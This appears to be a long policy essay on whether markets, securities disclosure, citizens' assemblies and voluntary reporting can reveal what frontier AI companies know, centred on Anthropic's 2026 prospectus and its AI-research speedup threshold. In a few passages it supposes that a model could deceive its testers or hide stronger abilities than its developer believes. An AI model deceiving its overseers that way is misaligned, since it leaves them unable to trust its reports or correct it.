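Interest rates can indicate what investors expect from AI as a whole, whoever builds it. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, and later in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be either much richer or dead soon. Less saving means higher real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. Low long-term real rates therefore suggest that investors expect neither outcome soon.

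A standard formula makes this precise:

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, it would be 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but the yearly risk of extinction were 5%, it would be 8%.

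Investors are unlikely to be certain of any of this, which makes the effect smaller. If they see a one-in-five chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% five years from now, the yield on a ten-year inflation-protected bond should rise from 3% to about 4.6%, on the same assumptions. A one-in-five chance of extinction within the ten years should instead raise it to about 5.2%.

The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds was around 1.5% when the essay appeared in January 2023. It was close to 2% for most of 2025 and slightly below 2% at the end of the year. That rise is small compared with what the formula implies, and it came before the events of 2026 that led AI forecasters to bring their dates forward sharply.

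One objection is that the formula predicts the level of rates poorly even without AI. It gives 3% in the example, but real rates were below zero for much of the 2010s and early 2020s. Government debt, ageing populations and central banks can all shift rates by a percentage point or two, as much as a one-in-five chance of explosive growth would. Rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth within ten years, but poor evidence of whether they put the chance at 2% or 20%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish partly answer this objection with data from many countries, showing that higher growth expectations went with higher long-term real rates.

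Another objection is that if most of the gains go to the owners of AI companies, workers who expect to lose their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term bond yields fell after major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Yields would be expected to rise if each release had made investors more confident of explosive growth. The fall could mean that the releases made extreme outcomes, good or bad, seem less likely to investors.

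Investors may also be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that anyone who thinks so can try to profit, for instance by taking out long-term loans at low interest rates or betting against long-term bonds. But a bet on extinction pays only if other investors come to share the fear early enough for the bettor to spend the profits.

The size of the bond market matters most in determining whether interest rates reveal what AI companies know. Kyle's insider can trade without limit, but an AI researcher with a few million dollars cannot noticeably move a market where hundreds of billions of dollars trade daily. Interest rates therefore mostly reflect how large investors interpret public information, and they can be low even if a few people at AI companies have good reason to expect something extraordinary.

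### What securities law makes companies tell investors

The law bars insiders from trading on most secrets, so prices depend on companies disclosing them. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose information that is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. They file an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports, and a Form 8-K within four business days of certain major events. A company that wants to list must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, and investors can sue it if the statement is misleading. Separate AI transparency laws cover some of the same companies but serve a different purpose.

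Companies have used these forms mainly to share good news about AI. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. An AI model classified the tone of the 7,440 filings with enough text, rating 66.6% positive, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral. Most concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and computing contracts, and few dealt with safety. The lack of safety information is more revealing than the tone, which alone does not prove that companies hid bad news. Firms often file 8-Ks to announce deals on any subject, and the study did not compare AI filings with others.

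Annual reports were not much better. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis in which 56% of the 500 largest American companies listed AI as a risk in their latest annual reports. But other research found that companies such as Netflix and Salesforce described such risks only in general terms, which give investors very little information because any company could use the same wording.

Strauss and colleagues propose a dedicated 8-K item for AI incidents, modelled on a 2023 rule that makes companies report serious cyberattacks within four business days. Each company's annual report would also have a section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, what could go wrong and which outside suppliers the company depends on. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would first explain which AI events count as material and would punish misleading claims.

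The proposed incident item would cover only events with a meaningful effect on the business, such as an outage, a model that misprices loans or an error that requires the company to compensate customers. If testing showed that a model can deceive its supervisors, that would not count unless it threatened sales, caused legal trouble or otherwise harmed the business. This limit makes the rule easier to apply but leaves out some of what the public most wants to know.

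The rules also matter only if companies have to follow them. Strauss and colleagues blame a 2012 law, the JOBS Act, for letting very large companies stay private. It raised the threshold at which a company must start reporting from 500 shareholders to 2,000, and staff who receive shares as pay do not count. A fund with many investors can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues recommend counting the investors behind such funds and capping how much a company may raise privately. Anthropic was still private when their paper appeared, and its listing has since shown what the reporting rules can bring out.

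### Anthropic's amended prospectus

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times before its shares began trading on 19 November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of a paragraph about the company's safety threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold covers a doubling in the pace of progress.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
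|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

In the last of these versions, Anthropic also removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card judging, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to meet the threshold through expected progress across models. But someone who read only the system card would have missed the more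 important news in the revised policy.

Securities law probably helped bring this out, since Anthropic had strong legal reasons to include a material change in its prospectus. But it may not have been the only cause. Anthropic might have announced its decision some other way if it had stayed private, and METR had published its estimate of a doubling five days before the 10 November amendment. METR had also calculated that figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's August risk report implied a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling.

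The disclosure told investors that Anthropic expected to cross an important line, but gave them too little evidence to check its reasoning. The company did not identify the future models, estimate how much they would speed up research or give a date. It had also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, saying they could help competitors.

The share price also cannot show how investors judged the news, because there is no market price from before the disclosure to compare the first day's price with. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, two days before trading began, so anyone who bought on the first day could already have read about the threshold.

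The prospectus also warns that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and it spends 90 pages on risks of all kinds (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. Lawyers have a reason to list every conceivable risk, because a company that has warned investors is harder to sue, but they have much less reason to state how likely each one is. Investors cannot price a risk properly without some idea of its probability.

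### What investors have no reason to ask

A share price reflects harm only as far as shareholders bear it. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and a new test shows that the chance of an accident costing the world $10 trillion is 2% instead of 1%. The expected cost to the world has risen by $100 billion. Shareholders can lose at most the $1 trillion their shares are worth, so the news should lower the company's value by no more than $10 billion, or 1%. If the courts would make the company pay only a tenth of its value, the drop is 0.1%, too small to notice on an ordinary trading day. Human extinction would destroy the company too, but investors who expect it gain nothing by holding cash instead of shares.

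A company's share price can even rise as the danger from its AI grows. If investors learn that AI is doubling the pace of a company's research, they may expect better products and higher profits and bid up the shares. The same news should worry anyone who doubts that safety work can keep pace. Someone who took the rising price as a sign that nothing was wrong would be mistaken.

| Public question | Do investors have a reason to care? | What a price can add |
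|---|---|---|
| Will the next model beat its rivals? | Yes, it affects sales | A useful early signal, especially for a company that does little else |
| Is AI speeding up the company's research? | Yes, it affects future profits | A sign that investors see a change, but not whether it is safe |
| Has a model caused an expensive failure? | Yes, if customers leave or sue | A rough estimate of the cost to the company |
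| Does a model have a dangerous ability that customers never see? | Only if it could lead to lawsuits, new rules or lost sales | Little |
| Could AI cause a global catastrophe? | Only up to the value of their shares | Very little |
| How much risk should society accept? | As citizens, but not as investors | Nothing |

Prices don't help answer the last question because they weight people by their money. An investor with a billion dollars can move a share price, while a nurse without savings cannot, although a disaster would hurt both. Market prices can help the public see which companies are pulling ahead and how much money is at stake, but deciding how much danger to accept in return requires a method that counts people equally.

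## Can citizens decide well about systems they cannot inspect?

The usual proposal for giving the public an equal say on AI is a mini-public, a small, roughly representative group of citizens who receive a briefing, deliberate and make recommendations. Mini-publics include citizens' assemblies and juries, whose members write recommendations together, and deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they deliberate.

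### The case for asking ordinary citizens

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that large, varied groups decide well because their members think differently. She draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which each person uses a few rules of thumb to search for the best solution to a problem. The best individual solvers tend to use similar rules, so they get stuck in the same places. Randomly chosen solvers use a wider range of rules, so when one gets stuck, another can often find an improvement. A random group can therefore beat a group of the best individuals. Choosing citizens by lot is a simple way to get this variety when nobody knows in advance which way of thinking a problem will need.

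The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson puts more weight on what citizens know. A policy affects people differently depending on where they live and what work they do, and they are often the first to notice when it fails. In one of her examples, village forestry groups in South Asia often excluded women, who gathered the firewood and knew the state of the forest, and the groups' rules worked worse as a result. Following John Dewey, Anderson treats policies as experiments. Governments learn what went wrong through elections, protests and a free press, and can then try something else. Teachers, patients and translators have similar first-hand knowledge of how AI affects them and where it fails.

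Anderson's argument depends on a society noticing its mistakes in time to correct them. That is a fair assumption for rules about chatbots in schools, but not for an irreversible failure.

### The case against

Sceptics such as the philosopher Jason Brennan reply that most voters know little about policy and have little reason to learn, since one vote almost never changes an election. Voters' mistakes tend to go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. If voters are wrong more often than right, Condorcet's theorem implies that a larger electorate is more likely to choose wrongly. Brennan also thinks that people have a right to competent decision-makers, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury.

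Mini-publics solve part of this problem. In an assembly of 41, if each of the other 40 is equally likely to vote either way, one member's vote decides the outcome about one time in eight, which is a good reason to pay attention. Members also get time to study the subject and experts to question, but they can learn only what the briefing and the experts tell them.

Secrecy also undermines the argument from diversity. Hong and Page assume in their model that everyone recognises a better solution as soon as somebody finds it. This is realistic for a crossword, where anyone can see that a word fits, but an assembly may be unable to tell which of two experts is right about a company's safeguards. Landemore's case is therefore strong when citizens can compare proposals for themselves, but much weaker when they have to judge unpublished test results.

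The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, and should look instead at enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A mini-public usually disbands after it reports, while a trade union or a newspaper can keep pressing a company for years.

### What groups do with facts that only some members know

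Psychologists have tested whether discussion brings scattered facts together. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had students in groups of four choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member saw only two of A's good points but all four bad ones. In one version, each member also saw all four of B's good points but only one of the bad. The four members together still held every fact, so they could have found that A was best by pooling what they knew. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

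Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split information. Discussion did not help. In the version that favoured B, support for A fell from 25% before discussion to 20% after, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. This happened even though the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked. Seven groups with split information chose A, but each had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

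Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. Somebody is more likely to mention a fact if more people know it. Suppose everyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of bringing it up. In a group of four, a fact that all the members know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. In an assembly of 40, a fact that everyone knows is almost certain to come up, but a fact that only one member knows still has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

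In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts. If "eight times" refers to odds, as is usual in such analyses, about a third of groups with split information would solve a problem that 80% of fully informed groups solve. Larger groups talked longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on what everyone already knew.

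Some results are better than those from 1985. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tested people as well as AI agents, and people's accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it. Their accuracy with full information was 60.4%, so discussion closed a little over half of the gap.

Organisers can improve on this by drawing out what only one person knows. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Appointing a devil's advocate also helps, according to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, though it increases personal conflict.

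An AI system can do some of this work. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring task in which each member held facts the others lacked. In two thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued against an early consensus, without knowing which candidate was best. All three members agreed on the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without help. Part of the gain may have come from agreement rather than better judgement, because the facilitated groups were also more likely to be unanimous. Even when the model addressed the whole group, most of the privately held facts about the best candidate went unshared, with members revealing an average of 2.3 out of six, up from 1.7.

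In all these experiments, someone in the room knew each missing fact. For frontier AI, the person who knows may be absent, and better facilitation cannot make up for that. Including an insider as one of 40 members would help, but the others might still never hear the crucial fact. An assembly would do better to question company staff directly as witnesses and to ask the organisers to list what the companies have declined to disclose.

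### What companies have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The project became known as Collective Constitutional AI. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than the version trained on Anthropic's own principles. But a small internal team, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026.

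OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants in 2023 and paid them to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method. People discuss a policy online, software looks for points of consensus across different groups, and GPT-4 turns those points into draft clauses. Experts and the public then revise the draft before a final vote.

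Landemore now wants AI companies to consult hundreds of millions of people through their chatbots, followed by slower deliberation among humans. She accepts that the chatbots could distort the result. The Economist compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. The companies would also control the models that summarise what people said about the companies.

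Meta has gone furthest in bringing people together to deliberate. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) describe its 2023 forum, run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat users. Meta chose the countries. Participants considered 38 proposals, on matters such as whether chatbots should remember past conversations or seem human, and received arguments for and against each one. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts. Another 1,108 people in a control group answered the surveys but did not deliberate.

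After the weekend, more participants in every country thought that AI had a positive impact. The share rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 percentage points in those two countries, so the more positive view of AI doesn't show that the briefing was one-sided. A bigger concern is that only 9.4% of the people first interviewed completed the forum, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but that cannot fully correct for a difference in interest. Comparison with the control group cannot reveal the problem either, because its members had also volunteered.

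In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft taking part. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India deliberated, and that academics and nonprofit organisations vetted the briefing. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as asking for the user's approval before completing an action. Executives welcomed the findings, but the announcement names no product or policy that a company changed because of them. The lab's *AI Wearables* records another forum, held with Meta, in which 550 people in the same two countries discussed wearable AI devices.

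Siu (2025), the lab's associate director, accepts that such exercises have limits. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, written nearly two years after Meta's forum on chatbots, she cites news reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines as a reminder that small groups still write the rules in private. She concludes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create incentives for public deliberation.

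### Assemblies outside the companies

When a public body or a university sets the agenda, the questions are usually about how people use AI. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab polled 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. That law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, in areas such as health care and housing, but not generative AI, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. In Ireland, a jury of 24 convened by a platform for patient organisations, science and industry spent the last four months of 2024 on AI in health care. It called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

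EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals from 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland, who met in November 2025. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

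Participants in these exercises lacked some relevant facts, but the gaps seldom prevented them from answering the question in front of them.

| Exercise | What participants could not know | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Whether training on their principles would produce the behaviour they wanted | Not for choosing principles, but they relied on Anthropic to test the result |
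| Meta's 2023 forum | What Meta's records show about how chatbots affect users | Little for deciding what chatbots should tell users; more for deciding whether to allow romantic relationships with them |
| 2025 forum on agents | How often agents had failed in companies' own tests | Little for requiring approval; a lot for deciding when to stop requiring it |
| Poll on Colorado's law | How a particular company's algorithm reaches its decisions | Little for deciding what rights people should have; a lot for judging whether that algorithm discriminates |
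| Irish health jury | How products still in development would perform on patients | Somewhat, though hospitals and regulators can test them before use |
| Snohomish County | How suppliers had trained their models | Little, because the county can observe the tools at work and stop using them |

These results are encouraging for public input on AI products, but they are weak evidence that it would work for frontier risks. Participants in the company exercises considered how products should behave. They were not asked whether a company should build a more capable model or let its models do more of its research, and those questions depend much more on private information.

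The choice of agenda matters as much as the choice of participants. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 citizens who would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates written by others, including frontier developers. Experts from government and industry would prepare the material for a three-month briefing. The council could compare the options carefully and still miss a problem that none of the authors had mentioned.

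### Should firms slow the automation of AI research?

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for frontier AI development to move at a more careful pace. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) want a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, to decide that pace. To decide whether companies should slow the automation of AI research, for example, the assembly would have to answer at least seven component questions.

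| Question | Kind | Who can answer it today? | Could a mini-public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much is AI speeding up research inside the companies? | Fact, mostly private | Company staff and evaluators with access, roughly | No |
| Would a slowdown give safety work time to catch up? | Fact, partly private | Nobody with confidence; insiders have the best evidence | No |
| Would rival companies and countries slow down too? | Fact, mostly private | Each knows only its own plans | No |
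| What would a delay cost patients, workers and businesses? | Fact, mostly public | Doctors, economists and others, within wide margins | Partly, with a good briefing |
| How much risk is worth accepting for earlier benefits? | Value | Citizens | Yes |
| Who should bear the costs of a delay or an accident? | Value | Citizens | Yes |
| If the evidence is unclear, should companies slow down or carry on? | Value | Citizens | Yes |

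Whether rivals will also slow down can by itself determine whether a company should. Landemore and Tang compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing ahead is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. A company should then slow down only if it is more than 60% sure that all its rivals will. If it has five rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep their word, the chance that all of them do is 59%, just below that threshold.

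Landemore and Tang conclude that companies need assurance more than coercion. That holds only if each company prefers a shared slowdown to winning the race. If a company would gain more by racing while the others slowed down, it would want to break the agreement precisely when it trusted the others to keep it. Which outcome companies prefer depends partly on how dangerous they think the race is, and an assembly cannot settle that by consulting its own values.

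A single yes-or-no vote would hide these differences. Suppose 60% of an assembly would slow research down if AI has doubled its pace, but only half of those members believe it has. If nobody else favours a slowdown, only 30% vote for one. An observer might conclude that the public opposes a slowdown, although a majority would support one if they knew the pace had doubled.

### Rules that start with "if"

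Citizens could avoid this by voting instead on a rule, such as one that requires companies to slow down if an evaluator finds that AI has doubled the pace of research. The citizens wouldn't need to know whether the pace had doubled. Participants in the 2025 forum on agents reached a rule of this kind when they accepted riskier uses only if the user approves each action.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum essay, defends a similar division of labour. Assemblies are too slow and lack the expertise to diagnose a technical incident, and sharing the details with them could be dangerous. But they can decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they stayed within those limits. Deciding in advance also avoids much of the delay of legislation, since an assembly can spend a year on a rule as long as it finishes before the emergency.

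Writing the rule still takes some factual knowledge. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without a slowdown, H the harm it would do, e the fraction of the risk that a slowdown would remove, and C the cost of slowing down. If citizens weigh expected costs and benefits, a slowdown is worthwhile when peH is greater than C, or

p > C/(eH)

Suppose citizens decide that the delay would be a thousandth as bad as the catastrophe, so that C/H = 0.001. If the delay would halve the risk, they should favor it once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.2%. If it would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1%. The threshold rises because of a technical fact, with no change in the citizens' values. Citizens could set the ratio and let experts work out the threshold, as long as the experts publish their estimate of e, the share of the risk that the delay would remove.

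Whether a rule applies also depends on its exact wording. METR's November estimate for Anthropic would roughly satisfy a rule that takes effect when the pace of progress has doubled. A rule that required AI's contribution alone to double the pace would not yet apply, because the AI Futures Project estimated that contribution at a factor of 1.7.

Somebody must also establish whether the condition holds, and a company that would have to slow down after finding a problem has a reason not to look for it. Citizens can reverse the burden of proof, so that companies must slow down unless an evaluator finds that the pace has not doubled. A company that kept its evidence secret would then have to slow down, but an honest company could also have to if its evidence were unclear. Given METR's range of 1.3 to 3, nobody could have shown with confidence in November that the speedup was below two. Citizens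 are entitled to decide whether to accept that drawback, which is the last question in the table.

Citizens would still depend on the evaluators. Landemore and Tang argue that when companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, those evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An independent assembly could set the thresholds and help choose the evaluators, which would answer part of that objection. But its members would have to take the findings on trust or press for the evidence, as a UK parliamentary committee did when it asked for an unredacted report.

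A conditional rule also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of when writing it. Citizens can decide what should happen if a model deceives its testers without knowing whether any model has done so, but someone has to tell them that this could happen. The company's own staff may be the first to know about a new kind of failure. An assembly could partly guard against this by adding a default for serious findings that no rule covers, such as a short pause while an evaluator investigates, and by meeting again when the evaluator reports something new.

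## What do firms disclose when nobody makes them?

A rule that slows AI research once its pace has doubled is useless if nobody outside the companies finds out that it has doubled. Companies volunteer some facts like this, and economists have an argument for expecting them to volunteer almost all of them, even the bad news. But their argument relies on several assumptions about companies and their audiences, most of which don't hold for frontier AI.

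### Why silence should look suspicious

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. In an AI version, a company tests a new model for dangerous behaviour and gets a result from 0 (alarming) to 100 (reassuring), with every result equally likely beforehand. The company wants outsiders to think the result is high. It can publish the result or stay silent, but it can't lie, and publishing costs nothing.

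If every company stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average result, 50, so any company with a higher result would gain by publishing. Once those companies published, outsiders would know that the silent ones had results below 50 and would assume 25. Companies with results between 25 and 50 would then publish too, and outsiders would assume 12.5 for the rest. This would continue until only a company with a result of 0 had no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

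The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If a company says only that its result is above 40, outsiders should assume it is barely above 40, because a company with a result of 60 would have said so.

### What stops the unravelling

Publishing usually costs something, such as staff time or help to rivals. Suppose the cost is equivalent to 10 points, and let t be the result at which a company doesn't mind whether it publishes. Companies below t stay silent, so outsiders assume that a silent company has a result of t/2. Publishing a result of t leaves the company with t − 10. The two are equal when

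t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

Companies therefore hide results below 20. The cut-off is always twice the cost, so if publishing cost 30 points, companies would hide everything below 60. If it cost 50, none would publish.

Ronald Dye described another obstacle in 1985: outsiders may not know whether a company has a result at all. Suppose that only 50 companies out of 100 have one. Of these, t/2 have results below t and stay silent, and their average result is t/2. The other 50 companies are silent because they have nothing to publish, and their models would have scored 50 on average. Outsiders cannot tell the two groups apart, so they assume the overall average for any silent company. At the cut-off, a company's own result equals that average:

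t = (50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2)/(50 + t/2)

Multiplying out gives t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41. Companies with results below 41 hide them. Outsiders treat these companies as if they had scored 41, although their average is about 21. The cut-off falls to 24 if outsiders know that 90% of companies have results, and to 9 if 99% do. Requiring companies to list the tests they have run, even without the results, should therefore lead them to disclose many of the results too.

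Unravelling also requires outsiders to be suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a second player, who had to guess it. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, and the first player earned more for a higher one. First players tended to hide low numbers, and many guessers guessed too high when shown nothing. The players who hid numbers had predicted this error fairly accurately. Guessers improved when they repeatedly learned what had been hidden, but the public seldom gets such feedback about companies.

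A few lenient outsiders are enough to make hiding worthwhile. If a quarter of outsiders assume 50 whenever a company is silent, the rest assume t/2, and the company cares about the average opinion, then the cut-off is t = 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × t/2, which again gives 20.

### One fact, several audiences

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on which results are good news. But an AI company's disclosures reach customers, investors, rivals and regulators at once, and the same fact can please some and alarm others. News that AI has doubled the pace of a company's research may please investors, for example, but prompt regulators to intervene and rivals to copy the method.

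Suppose the number now measures how much AI speeds up a company's research, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (dramatically). The company gains points equal to investors' estimate of the number, but loses 60 points if regulators think the number is above 60. A company at 80 that publishes its number is left with 20 points. In one stable outcome, only companies with numbers between about 49 and 60 publish them. Companies with lower numbers stay silent to hide them from investors, and companies with higher numbers do so to hide them from regulators. The average among silent companies is about 49, so they avoid the 60-point loss.

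An outsider who sees no number then cannot tell whether research has sped up a little or a lot. Full disclosure is also a stable outcome in this example, provided everyone takes silence to mean 0. The outcome depends on what outsiders have learned to expect.

### What companies publish

Developers began most of their current disclosures voluntarily, before laws required some of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their models and business practices. The simple theory predicts complete unravelling, which would produce scores near 100, but the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed some criteria and added companies, so the fall does not measure exactly how much more secretive developers became.

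Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the best-known developers, scored in the middle of the transparency index. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history. Both companies published nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

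Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four such companies earned on average about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing what goes into their models. Business customers can refuse to sign a contract until they have seen the documentation, so these companies may lose sales if they stay silent. But four companies is a small sample, and Stanford HAI thinks transparency depends mainly on each company's own priorities, with no strong industry-wide incentives for or against it.

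System cards have sometimes come late or not at all. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that both companies had promised the White House that they would report on significant new models. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and some people argued that the promise did not require a report on the day of release. Until Google published its results, outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model at all, which is the situation Dye described.

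A system card can also leave readers unable to judge a model's risk. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for publishing its tests of biological risk but could not tell from them whether o1-preview met the company's own definition of "high risk". *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of the users thought that current transparency practices met their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The researchers found many of the policymakers through personal contacts, so those policymakers may have been unusually well informed.

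Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. These are partly promises, which outsiders can check only if they are specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect the limits of a young industry.

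Many of the weaknesses made it hard for outsiders to hold a company to its framework. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. A company that says it "may consider" pausing development has not committed to pausing. Some commitments also weakened between versions, and Stelling and colleagues note that readers can't tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company lists its changes and explains them. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

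### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's risk reports go further than most voluntary disclosure. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, discusses its safety case at length, including the possibility that Anthropic's models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the main risk assessment.

Anthropic's 186-page report disclosed that the company had two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Staff were heavily using the stronger one, Model 2, to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it did not have to reveal, though he added the condition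 that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

One omission became public in November. The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and that the company was less confident of this than before. Only the private version that METR read said that the factor might exceed two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

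The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's safety threshold is a doubling. The doubling is measured against the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic. Suppose the central estimate was 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true factor exceeded two would then be about 37%. A reader told only that the factor was below two would probably have guessed a much smaller chance.

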